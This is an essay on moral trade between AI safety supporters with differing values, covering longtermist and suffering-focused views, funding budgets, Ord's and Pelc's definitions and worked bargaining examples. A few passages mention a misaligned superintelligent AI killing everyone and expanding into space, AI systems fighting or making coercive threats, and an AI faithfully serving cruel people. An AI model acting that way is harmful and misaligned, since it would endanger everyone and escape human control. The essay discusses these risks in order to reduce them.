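# Moral trade between supporters of AI safety who hold different values

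## Who supports AI safety, and where their values divide them

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The people who fund and do this work agree on much of it but disagree about its purpose. Some want humanity to survive so that a vast and happy future can follow. Others mainly fear that the future will hold suffering on a scale never seen before. Still others focus on animals, AI systems that may turn out to be sentient (able to feel), or the people alive now.

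Such differences make moral trade possible. In a moral trade, each party does something that the other values more, and both judge the result better than what they would have got by acting alone. In one documented case, the Effective Altruism Foundation reached an agreement in 2019 with Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. How much such a trade can achieve depends on how far the parties' values really differ and how much money and effort each controls.

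### What the groups want

Longtermists give great weight to the long-run future because far more beings may live in it than are alive today. They usually also want that future to exist and to flourish. On this view, extinction would be a disaster both because everyone would die and because everything that might have come later would never happen. Most longtermists consider the second loss much larger.

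Suffering-focused people give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or new lives. Those who are also longtermists focus on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A future can be very good on average and still contain suffering on that scale. In an enormous civilization where 99% of individuals live very well and 1% suffer greatly, that 1% could outnumber everyone who has ever suffered on Earth. Many longtermists would still consider this future well worth having, while a suffering-focused person might want to prevent it. S-risks can arise from indifference as well as cruelty. Factory farming grew out of indifference, and better technology could increase the harm that indifference causes.

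A looser, welfare-focused group cares mainly about beings who exist now or foreseeably will. Its members don't need a theory of the far future, and they differ over whose welfare they focus on. Someone who cares about farmed chickens and someone who cares about malaria may have little in common beyond their impatience with arguments about the far future. Longview Philanthropy's *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* invited proposals in 2026 on whether AI systems could be conscious, what moral and legal standing they might have, and how society should respond. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving program of $10–30 million on how advances in AI will affect human health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries.

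### Upside-focused and downside-focused views

Lukas Gloor, a former manager of a grant fund for reducing s-risks, sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice. He calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends making very good outcomes more likely.

Gloor illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is, including poverty and factory farms, and a 10% chance that a civilization spreads through space and fills it with suffering minds. One project, call it Paradise, would make the first future free of suffering. Another, call it Prevention, would make the second future one percentage point less likely and the first one percentage point more likely.

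Let S be the suffering in the carry-on-as-now future, and let the terrible future contain N times as much. In expectation, Paradise prevents 0.1 × S of suffering and Prevention prevents 0.01 × (N − 1) × S, so Prevention prevents more when N is greater than 11. A civilization spread across galaxies could contain far more suffering than eleven Earths. But this calculation leaves out happiness. If the paradise would also span galaxies, an upside-focused person can accept all these numbers and still choose Paradise.

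### One act, opposite verdicts

On an upside-focused view, a program that stops an engineered pandemic from killing everyone is among the best things anyone could do, because it preserves humanity's whole future. Anyone who cares about people alive today would also value it, because those people would otherwise die.

The verdict is much less comfortable for downside-focused views, because human extinction would prevent the s-risks that settling space from Earth could bring. Extinction might leave some suffering elsewhere unrelieved, but Gloor gives that possibility little weight because the universe looks empty. Gloor also thinks that civilization would probably recover from most catastrophes that could threaten humanity. On these estimates, a large biological or nuclear disaster has an 80–93% chance of only delaying space settlement, and preventing all such disasters would make settlement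 10–20% more likely. Prevention has the real benefit of avoiding the risk that survivors rebuild with worse values and more conflict, but Gloor tentatively concludes that this does not make up for the added danger.

These are one person's rough guesses, as Gloor acknowledges, and they don't justify letting people die. Gloor holds that downside-focused altruists should not increase the risk of extinction, and that reducing it can be part of a fair compromise with people who have other values. Still, a suffering-focused donor who considers only their own goals has little reason to pay for pandemic prevention, while a longtermist has strong reason to do so.

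Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend them to have, divides the groups less. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no one to settle space, but a superintelligent AI that killed everyone would probably expand into space itself, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. It might create sentient programs as workers or run simulations full of creatures that suffer. It might also fight other AI systems, with terrible results. Downside-focused people hesitate about preventing extinction by disease only because such an extinction would rule out space settlement, so they don't have the same reason to hesitate about preventing extinction by AI. A well-aligned AI with some concern for suffering would be good for every group.

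The agreement has limits, because alignment could go almost right. An AI might faithfully serve people who are cruel or careless. It might adopt a definition of suffering that leaves out minds we would later come to care about, which also worries advocates for animals and AI systems. An error in an attempt to create as many happy minds as possible could produce vast numbers of unhappy ones. A hostile AI could exploit an aligned AI's values by threatening to violate them. Gloor concludes that alignment work is probably positive for downside-focused views, but that its possible results vary widely. Suffering-focused people therefore have strong opinions about which alignment work gets done and how carefully.

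### Disagreements about values and disagreements about facts

Some disputes between these groups come from different beliefs about the world rather than different values. "Suffering-focused" describes what a person cares about, while "downside-focused" describes what their values recommend given their beliefs about the world, so a person can be one without being the other.

One donor might consider a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness equally important, but believe that a dollar can either prevent three units of suffering or create one of happiness. This donor is downside-focused in practice. Another might consider suffering twice as important as happiness, but believe that a dollar can either create five units of happiness or prevent one of suffering. This donor is upside-focused in practice, despite giving more weight to suffering.

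Which projects people support depends a lot on their forecasts about the future. Gloor guesses that a near-ideal future is about 40 times less likely than the broad range of futures in which humanity or its successors settle space but things turn out far worse. Someone with exactly the same values who thought the two equally likely might well fund different projects. They could argue with Gloor about history, economics and the design of AI systems, and one might persuade the other.

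One way to tell whether two people disagree about facts or values is to ask what each would fund if both accepted the same forecast. Any disagreement that disappears was about facts, and research can reduce it. Moral trade addresses the disagreement about values that remains. In real disputes the two kinds are hard to separate, partly because people who dread a bad future also tend to spend more time thinking about how it could happen.

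### Who holds the money in late 2026

Bargaining power depends partly on budgets, which are very unequal. The most reliable figures come from the funders: Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant announcement, Macroscopic's job advertisement *Operations manager, finance and compliance*, and the grant list on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides estimates where these sources lack figures.

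| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety only | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy, AI safety only | Over $60 million | About $350 million (estimate) | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI safety only | None | About $250 million (estimate) | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | Up to $100 million, including investments and animal welfare | *AI safety funder bulletin*; Macroscopic |
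| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million | $20–40 million, all causes | *AI safety funder bulletin*; Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| CLR Fund (s-risks) | $1,300 | £1,200 and $5,000 in listed grants | Center on Long-Term Risk |

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of what the bulletin's funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026, but it is hard to place in any one group. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across causes that include global health and farm animals as well as AI. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in the letter that budget choices between worldviews are still sometimes zero-sum, so part of the conflict between values occurs within a single organization.

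Most of that money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few smaller causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It did not list them, but a commenter in the forum thread *An update from Good Ventures* named wild animals, all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp) and digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be sentient.

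A large funder can provide most of a small field's income with a small share of its own budget. The charity Wild Animal Initiative reported in its *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* that Open Philanthropy had been giving it $2 million a year, about half the charity's budget. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, made a non-binding commitment to cover the gap until the end of 2026. Good Ventures has since softened its position on digital minds and is apparently open to funding such work again, according to *Digital minds in 2025*, but there is no sign of a similar return to wild animals. Coefficient Giving has some room to work around these limits, since over $200 million of its 2025 giving came from other donors. Anyone bargaining with it still needs to know which donors' money it is offering.

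The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of its 2025 round went to AI. For 2026 the fund added a separate animal welfare round of $2–4 million, partly because it thinks the way humans treat animals now may shape how AI systems later treat all sentient life. The fund therefore has a longtermist reason to support a cause that welfare-focused donors care about.

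Organizations dedicated to suffering-focused longtermism have much less money. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies s-risks, especially those from advanced AI, and the CLR Fund makes grants to outside researchers and students. The fund cannot pay for the Center's own work, so its tiny recent grant totals understate what the Center spends. The fund was more active in the past, and one grant to the University of Michigan in 2021 was for $251,060.

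Macroscopic Ventures is a far larger potential ally. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists the Center among Macroscopic's past grantees and describes a focus on conflict between AI systems, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and AI welfare. A suffering-focused donor might well choose these priorities, but a longtermist could defend all of them too, so they don't prove that Macroscopic's values are suffering-focused. Even if all of Macroscopic's 2026 budget counted as suffering-focused money, Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget would be about ten times as large.

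Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth, so a small group with rare expertise may have more to offer than you would expect from its budget.

Donations from Anthropic, its founders and its staff may soon make all these sums look modest. The company, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees will also have fortunes to give. About half of the staff take part in the company's donation matching, and early hires could have their gifts matched three to one, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits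 5% of the company's shares to a planned fund, subject to stockholder approval, and gives help for workers whom AI disrupts as an example of what the fund might support.

Giving linked to OpenAI is harder to estimate. Olson reports that the company's foundation owns 26% of it, but that is institutional money, and how much the staff will give is unknown. Pollard cites a rough calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, but the figure does not separate out OpenAI's employees.

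Nobody yet knows which values will guide how this money is spent. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are already seeking donations from the new donors, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A small shift in the donors' priorities could substantially change the current balance of funding. If 1% of the Anthropic founders' pledge went to reducing s-risks, that would be $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

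## What counts as a moral trade

Only some dealings between donors and researchers with such different aims are moral trades. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea in *Moral Trade* (2015), where he defines it as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". He explains it with two imaginary pairs of people.

Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help the world's poor. He thinks animals don't matter morally, and he eats meat mainly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and they check in with each other once a year. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and would not have given 1% just to fight poverty. The deal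 roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Paul moves several hundred dollars a year to a cause he cares about by giving up meat, which he won't much miss.

Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity to fight a bill in Congress, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports the bill. An onlooker points out that the two gifts would cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, so they send it the whole $2,000 instead.

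The second deal doesn't require the two to have planned equal donations. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, each could still redirect $1,000, leaving $9,000 for gun control. They also don't have to agree on which campaign gets more out of a dollar. Suppose each thinks their own side gets twice as much as the other. Rebecca then thinks Christopher's $1,000 cancels only $500 of hers, so without the deal, the two donations together are worth the same to her as $500 for gun rights. With the deal, Oxfam gets $2,000. She should accept if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights, and Christopher can reason in the same way.

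### Pure and mixed trades

Ord calls a moral trade pure when both parties think the result is morally better, and mixed otherwise. Rebecca and Christopher's deal is pure. So is Victoria and Paul's, if we take the definition literally, although each of them also makes a small personal sacrifice. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, because she would get a result she considers morally better and the stranger would get money.

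A lot of ordinary charity work is mixed trade in this sense. Ord's example is a donor who in effect pays a charity's employees to do good they would not otherwise have done. A foundation that hires an engineer with no interest in s-risks to study s-risks does much the same. Bargains between funders are more likely to be pure, since each funder judges the result by its own moral view.

Two charities can also make a deal that both consider morally good without making a moral trade. Ord imagines one charity swapping a car for another's help redesigning a website. The directors may have different moral views, but the swap would work just as well if they agreed, because each charity lacks something the other can spare.

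### Pelc's stricter test

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc thinks Ord's account doesn't clearly separate moral trade from ordinary trade. He adds a condition that each party must care about what the other believes and how the other acts, so each would be happiest if the other came to share its views. In an ordinary trade, someone who loves raspberries can be glad that a neighbor prefers blueberries, because the two can swap. But a committed vegetarian isn't glad that other people eat meat, even if some of them are willing to bargain.

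Under this condition, Pelc classes a shift swap between a Jewish and a Christian colleague as conventional trade, although it looks like moral trade. The Jewish colleague works at Christmas and the Christian colleague works on Shabbat, so both can honor their own holy days, which matters to them morally. But neither is trying to change how the other worships, and the difference in their religions is convenient for both.

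Ord doesn't discuss this case, but the original definition seems to cover it, since the colleagues could not make this swap if they kept the same holy days. Ord also explicitly includes moral differences that arise only from who a person is. For example, two people might each believe that they must never lie themselves, but have no view about whether others should. Pelc says all of Ord's examples meet the stricter condition, but this one apparently doesn't, because such a person need not care whether anyone else lies. The stranger whom Victoria pays to give up meat doesn't meet it either.

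The two definitions can also differ in the other direction. Pelc counts the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other wealthy countries pay to reduce deforestation in Brazil, as a moral trade. Both sides may value the rainforest, but Brazil gives it less weight relative to economic development, partly because Brazil is poorer. If wealth alone explains the difference, the deal looks a lot like Ord's example of the car and website. Pelc suggests that Brazil may instead be weighing the forest against the moral importance of relieving poverty, to which Norway gives relatively less weight. If so, the deal rests on a moral difference, and both definitions count it as a moral trade.

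The choice of definition seldom matters for AI safety, because people who fear extinction or s-risks care about what everyone does, not only about their own conduct. The definitions would give different results if two researchers swapped assignments to avoid breaking their personal moral rules, one against taking an AI company's money and the other against experimenting on animals. Ord's definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require anyone to find out what the parties wish each other believed.

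### Backing the same project for different reasons

A utilitarian and a Hindu may both promote vegetarianism, for different reasons. Ord calls this a local alliance and distinguishes it from moral trade. Some writers use "moral trade" more loosely. *Moral trade* (Donnelly, 2017) uses the term whenever people with different values cooperate and get a result that is better by both sets of values than either could have achieved alone, which includes many alliances. The distinction matters because allies who would have done the same things anyway don't need to negotiate or rely on each other's promises.

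To tell an alliance from a trade, we can ask what each party would have done without the other. Consider a suffering-focused funder that pays for research on cooperation between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports such research with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, and plenty of people with no special interest in s-risks like the work too. The foundation's trustees include two scientists from Google DeepMind, and an OpenAI researcher is among its advisers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants for research on the risks that arise when many actors' AI agents interact. (ARIA is a British government research agency.)

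None of this makes the original funding a trade, because Macroscopic Ventures was paying for one of its own priorities. A funder concerned only with s-risks would also have good reason to pay for the work, even if nobody else valued it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists research on AI designs less prone to destructive conflict among the most robust targeted ways to reduce these risks.

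A trade could still arise over which cooperation research to fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that the abilities that let an AI system commit to a beneficial agreement could also let it commit to a coercive threat. A suffering-focused funder might care about threats far more than a longtermist funder does. Suppose it agreed to fund a general research program it considered second-best, and in return the longtermist funder paid for threat-prevention work it would otherwise have skipped. This would be a moral trade, since each would be funding work because the other valued it more.

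### Persuasion

Moral trade differs from persuasion in that it changes what people do without changing what they value. The research group Forethought treats the two as separate routes to a good future. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about preventing litter, so Bob starts recycling in exchange for Annie no longer littering, though neither has persuaded the other. On a much larger scale, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups could think the result close to ideal without agreeing on what an ideal future is.

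According to Pelc, each party would prefer to persuade the other, and trade only narrows a gap that persuasion would close. Successful persuasion also removes the reason for the trade. If Paul comes to care about animals for their own sake, Victoria no longer needs to give him anything in return for what he would now do anyway.

Partial persuasion can make trade harder, though. In Forethought's example, two people both consider worship supremely important but worship different gods. They may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no single act of worship can serve both gods. Similarly, two donors who both want to fill the future with happy digital minds, but disagree about which experiences count as happy, may find it harder to bargain with each other than with a malaria donor.

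### Hedging by one undecided person

A donor who is 60% confident in a longtermist view and 40% confident in a suffering-focused one might fund projects that suit each. This reasoning resembles moral trade because in both cases one can score every option by each view, then discard any option if another is better by one view and at least as good by the other.

Ord points out that a trade has a default outcome if no deal is made, whereas moral uncertainty has no equivalent. Either party to a trade can refuse a deal, so neither will accept less than it would get without one. A single donor who is unsure which moral view is right has no such constraint, and may give each view a fair share of the budget or give the less likely view nothing.

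When Coefficient Giving divides money between worldviews, it is hedging to the extent that one decision-maker controls the whole budget. The division looks more like a bargain if separate donors can withhold their shares.

Ord also considers a borderline case. Alex badly wants to fly from Boston to Paris but worries about climate change, so Alex pays to offset twice the flight's carbon emissions and then goes. This is better than staying home both for Alex's own interests and by Alex's moral standards. Ord sees it as a kind of trade within one person but leaves it out of the formal definition.

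### Bets between people with different forecasts

Two funders with identical values can make a deal if they expect different things to happen. For example, one funder (Early) thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will be able to do every human job by 2032, and the other (Late) thinks the chance is 20%. They agree that Late will move $1 million into Early's grant budget if this happens, and that Early will move $1 million into Late's if it doesn't. If each counts only the money in its own budget, Early expects to gain $400,000 and Late expects to gain $600,000.

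Both are pleased with the deal, but they can't both be right about the odds. If the true chance is *p*, Early's expected gain in millions of dollars is 2*p* − 1 and Late's is 1 − 2*p*. The deal is good for Early only if *p* is above one half and for Late only if it is below, so no single forecast makes it good for both.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), the economists Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler object to treating deals based on incompatible beliefs as clear improvements, because at least one party may be mistaken. Deals based on different tastes don't require anyone to be mistaken. To the usual requirement that everyone prefers the deal, the economists add that there must be some set of beliefs that all the parties could share and that would justify the deal for each of them.

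Early and Late fail this test, and their deal isn't a moral trade anyway, because they have the same values. They would probably do better to compare their evidence. Rebecca and Christopher pass the test even when each overrates their own side's campaign. If both believed the campaigns were equally effective, they would still want to send the money to Oxfam. The test also works for real funders, who usually differ in both values and forecasts. If both would still accept a deal under some shared forecast, the deal isn't only a bet on whose forecast is right.

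The contrast between tastes and beliefs is harder to draw for moral realists, who think moral questions have objectively correct answers. If they are right, a party to a moral trade can be mistaken in its values, much as Early or Late is mistaken about the odds. Ord replies that this makes no difference to the theory, since people also trade shares because their beliefs differ. That explains why the parties would want to trade, but Gilboa and colleagues hesitate to call such trades improvements. Ord's better argument is that people's moral views probably cluster around the truth, so making the world better by those views is more likely to help than to harm.

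### Stated and unstated terms

Some moral trades are explicit, meaning that the parties say what each will do. Kaufman (2015) describes a small, real example in *Ethics trading*. A vegan friend missed eating cheese, so Kaufman sometimes passes up meat he would otherwise have eaten, and in exchange the friend has some cheese.

However, a threat with stated terms is still not a trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, and Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob pays her. Bob may prefer paying to refusing, but as Forethought points out, he will probably think the world is worse either way than if Alice had never been around. In an honest trade, if the parties don't reach a deal, they do what they would have done anyway, not something one of them planned just to get better terms.

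Other bargains are implicit and rest on an expectation that the other side will reciprocate. For example, a longtermist researcher at an AI company might spend two weeks on a safeguard against s-risks, such as a check that a coding error can't make a model pursue the reverse of its goals. Longtermists don't want s-risks either, so the researcher may think the safeguard is worth two weeks on its own merits. If not, the work is a favor to suffering-focused colleagues. The favor is a gift if the researcher expects nothing back. It is half of an implicit trade if the researcher expects help in return, for example with an alignment problem that those colleagues would otherwise have ignored, and would stop doing such favors if nothing ever came.

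The gift and the implicit trade can look the same to an outsider. The people involved may also disagree about which it was, with the researcher expecting a return that the colleagues don't know they owe. Explicit terms prevent that misunderstanding, but Ord notes that each side must still trust that the other would not have done its part anyway.

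## What bargaining can gain that screening for agreement cannot

Since trades depend on that kind of trust, funders might prefer to avoid them and pay only for work everyone approves of. Under this policy, called robustness screening, funders support an intervention only if it is not harmful according to any moral view under consideration. *Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann 2020) lists work that people who care about the long-run future can nearly all support, whether or not they give priority to reducing suffering. The list includes spreading concern for all sentient beings, preventing wars between great powers, careful work on AI safety and governance, and keeping malevolent leaders from gaining permanent control.

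Baumann wants to reduce infighting and doesn't propose banning work that fails the screen. Applied as a strict rule, though, screening for agreement would exclude a lot, even pandemic prevention if Gloor's tentative estimates are right.

People who bargain judge a set of projects or commitments as a package. Each party asks whether it prefers the whole package to the no-deal outcome, in which everyone funds what they had planned to fund. All parties can prefer the package even if every project in it would fail a screen for agreement.

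### Projects that fail alone and pass together

A campaign that raises the price of fish may lead people to eat more chicken, and one that raises the price of chicken may lead them to eat more fish. A donor who doesn't know how to weigh a fish against a chicken can't be sure that either campaign alone does more good than harm. Running both could reduce the consumption of both animals. This case comes from *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about donors who are unsure of their values and of the effects of their gifts. It also gives an example with made-up numbers for the lowest and highest plausible effect of one unit of money.

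| Intervention | People | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| Farmed animal work | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| Wild animal work | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |

Each intervention might harm at least one group, so none passes a screen for agreement. But suppose the donor spends one unit on global health, four on farmed animals and five on wild animals. Even if every effect turns out as badly as it plausibly could, all three groups benefit: people gain 100 − 40 − 50 = 10, farmed animals gain −300 + 400 − 50 = 50, and wild animals gain −50 − 400 + 500 = 50.

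That donor only has to do better than nothing, whereas parties to a bargain have to do better than they would have done separately, which is usually harder. Ord imagines two people who spend their Sunday afternoons on separate moral projects. They would get much more done as a team, but each thinks joining the other's project would be slightly worse than continuing alone, so on any one Sunday somebody would refuse. If they agree to alternate between the projects, both can do better than they would alone. A senator with a deciding vote makes a similar deal when they support several government bills in return for the one policy they care about most.

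Bargaining theory has a formal version of this result. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, study two self-interested software agents that must divide several "pies" before a deadline. Suppose there are two pies, and the first agent values all of pie one at 3 and all of pie two at 1, while the second agent has the opposite values. The first agent makes an offer. If the second refuses, both pies shrink by half and the second makes the final offer, which lets it keep everything left. The first agent must therefore offer at least as much as the second would get by waiting.

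If the agents settle each pie separately, the second agent gets half of each, and both end up with a value of 2. If they settle the pies together, the first agent can offer the second two-thirds of pie two, which is also worth 2 to the second agent. The first agent then keeps all of pie one and a third of pie two, worth 3⅓ to it, so it gains and the second agent is no worse off.

Fatima and colleagues show that the package deal, in which the parties settle all issues together, is the best procedure for each party in every setting they consider. Settling issues separately can miss gains, although finding the best package may take more computation. Their agents divide things that both want, so the model doesn't cover projects that one side would pay to stop.

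### Two funders and five projects

The following invented example includes such projects. L, a longtermist funder, and S, a suffering-focused funder, each have 10 units of money. Project A builds shelters that would help civilization recover from a catastrophe. A2 builds the same shelters but spends some of the money on making the recovered society less likely to be cruel or warlike. Project B campaigns against settling space, while B2 campaigns for strong protections against suffering before anyone settles it. Project C is research on preventing wars between great powers.

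| Project | Value per unit to L | Value per unit to S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −8 |
| B | −8 | 10 |
| A2 | 9 | −1 |
| B2 | −1 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Without a deal, L funds A and S funds B, because each option does the most good by its funder's values, whatever the other funder does. Only C passes the screen for agreement.

| Approach | Projects funded | Total value to L | Total value to S |
|---|---|---|---|
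| Acting alone | 10 units to A, 10 to B | 100 − 80 = 20 | −80 + 100 = 20 |
| Screening | 20 units to C | 60 | 60 |
| Bargaining | 10 units to A2, 10 to B2 | 90 − 10 = 80 | −10 + 90 = 80 |

Both funders do better by screening than by acting alone, because they stop working against each other. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes the same kind of gain among people who mostly want different things for themselves but all care a little about a shared moral goal. Each would rather spend their own money on themselves, but all of them can be better off if everyone spends on the shared goal instead. *The value of moral diversity* extends the point to groups whose main goals compete for the same resources.

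The bargain does better still, although A2 and B2 both fail the screen. A strict screen treats a harm of 1 the same as a harm of 8, so L has no reason to turn A into A2. In a bargain, L can offer S that change. L loses 1 per unit, and S is spared a harm of 7.

Real bargains of this kind depend on finding projects like A2 and B2. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a race to build the first AI with general human-level abilities between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. The winner will decide what happens to nature. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race.

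The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals. They would start with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and would keep some of every species. The ecologists might consider this about 60% as good as winning. Each side would then be certain to get about 60% of the value it places on winning.

Sometimes one project can serve both sides almost fully. Forethought calls this a hybrid good and gives the example of people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom. They might agree to build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

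### Why the two scores cannot be added together

L's and S's numbers are on separate scales, so the fact that both get 80 from the bargain doesn't mean that they gain equally. If we multiplied all of S's numbers by 1,000, S would get 20,000 by acting alone, 60,000 by screening and 80,000 by bargaining. S would still rank the three in the same order, and L's numbers would not change. The case for the bargain relies only on comparing each funder's own results under the three options.

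This is useful because philosophers disagree about whether anyone can compare amounts of value across moral theories. *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) argues that such comparisons are not meaningful. A bargain doesn't need them, but each funder must be able to weigh gains against losses by its own values. L, for example, must judge that the 90 it gains from A2 outweighs the 10 it loses from B2. Some moral views contain absolute prohibitions, and if S thought A2 broke one, no amount of B2 would make the package acceptable.

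Packages would be less necessary if scores could be added across groups. A commenter on the hedging post pointed out that if a package has a positive total for every group, its sum across groups is also positive, so at least one project in it must have a positive sum by itself. In the table of animal and health projects, wild animal work has a positive sum even in the worst case (−10 − 10 + 100 = 80), so a donor who trusted that sum could fund only that work. A2 would likewise score 9 − 1 = 8 and need no partner.

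The post's author accepted this for the example but replied that packages can still help when the uncertainties offset each other. Suppose one project is worth somewhere between −1 and 2, and another is always worth 1 minus the value of the first. Either project alone might do harm, but together they are always worth 1. The author admitted that the uncertainties of real projects are unlikely to offset each other this exactly.

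### When trade deserves no credit

Suppose L and S now object much less to each other's first choices, so that A is worth 10 to L and −2 to S, and B is worth −2 to L and 10 to S. Acting alone then gives each funder 100 − 20 = 80. A and B still fail the screen, so screening still gives 60. The bargain over A2 and B2 still gives 80.

L and S could have got the same 80 by ignoring each other. The difference of 20 per funder between the last two figures therefore comes from the screen rather than from trade, and they could avoid that loss by dropping the screen, without making a deal.

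To find out what trade adds, we have to compare it with the no-deal outcome. In the original example, S's switch from B to B2 spares L a harm of 7 per unit, and L gives up only 1 per unit by switching from A to A2. In the revised example, L gives up 1 to be spared 1, so the exchange is pointless. Pelc's general condition is that the giver loses less by making a commitment than the receiver gains from it. When both sides give something up, they don't need a common scale, because each can compare what it gives with what it gets by its own values.

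Trade also adds nothing when the best project passes the screen. If C were worth 11 per unit to each funder, both would choose it without talking to each other. If C were worth 5, each would still prefer its own first choice when acting alone, but if both kept to the screen they would get 100 each, which is more than they would get from A2 and B2. C breaks even with A2 and B2 at 4 per unit, since 20 × 4 = 80. Bargaining therefore has less to add where the groups already share a strong option. Alignment research done with care to avoid the worst failures may be such an option, while pandemic prevention is a more promising subject for a deal.

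Some parties have nothing to trade because they are opposed on the only issue that matters to them. Tomasik's example is an AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips and another that wants to turn everything into staples. If both are indifferent to risk and the first has a two-thirds chance of winning control of all resources, neither gains from a deal that guarantees the first two-thirds of the resources and the second the rest. Both could gain if staples were designed to hold paperclips inside them, because the same material could then serve both goals.

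People usually care about more than one thing, but Pelc worries that political polarization is reducing the number of separate issues on which they can trade. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, Pelc found that the views least connected to party were those on protecting nature and on the health and welfare of people and animals. At the other extreme, Pelc imagines a population in which each person cares intensely about one issue and is indifferent to everyone else's. If trading cost nothing, they could all do as well as if they had agreed on a single issue from the start. L and S are in between, since they disagree about settling space but both want to prevent wars.

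Even parties with several concerns may gain little by splitting resources. For example, a funder might believe that its project works only at full scale. Tomasik gives an extreme case, in which someone thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. This person would prefer an even chance of using all the available matter, M, to using half of it for certain, because the gamble is worth M²/2 on average and the certain half is worth only M²/4.

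Finally, negotiation can cost more than it gains. If L and S each spend *k* units on negotiating, each ends up with 8 × (10 − *k*). The deal beats acting alone if *k* is below 7.5, but it beats screening only if *k* is below 2.5, a quarter of each budget. Costs could rise quickly if the two sides disagree about what they are exchanging. Tomasik suggests that opposing campaign groups seldom agree to cancel out their spending partly because each overrates its own effectiveness. Their work may also be only partly opposed. Planned Parenthood, for example, provides health services as well as lobbying for abortion rights.

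### What screening does better

Screening avoids nearly all of these difficulties. L can apply the rule today without finding a partner, revealing its plans or relying on anyone's promise. A bargain is risky for L because S could accept L's change to A and then quietly fund B anyway.

But L's result still depends on what S does. If L funds C while S keeps funding B, L gets 30 − 80 = −50 and S gets 30 + 100 = 130. A funder that cares only about its own goals would then regret screening. It would have reason to screen only if it expected the other funder to do the same, which starts to look like an implicit trade. Screening makes more sense for a donor who is undecided between the two views, or who thinks it wrong to fund things that other thoughtful people consider harmful.

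Screening can also protect moral views whose supporters have no money. As Tomasik acknowledges, those with more power get more of what they want in a bargain. Suppose a third group, W, cares about wild animals and has no budget. It values A2 and B2 at −5 per unit each and C at 1. The bargain between L and S is worth −100 to W, which has nothing to offer them in exchange for stopping. A screen that included W's view would block both projects, and W would gain 20 from C.

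Ord accepts that a moral trade can make the world worse by the values of people outside it. He thinks such harms are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views take part in trading, and he expects many trades to help outsiders as well. This offers little reassurance to a group that lacks the resources to take part.

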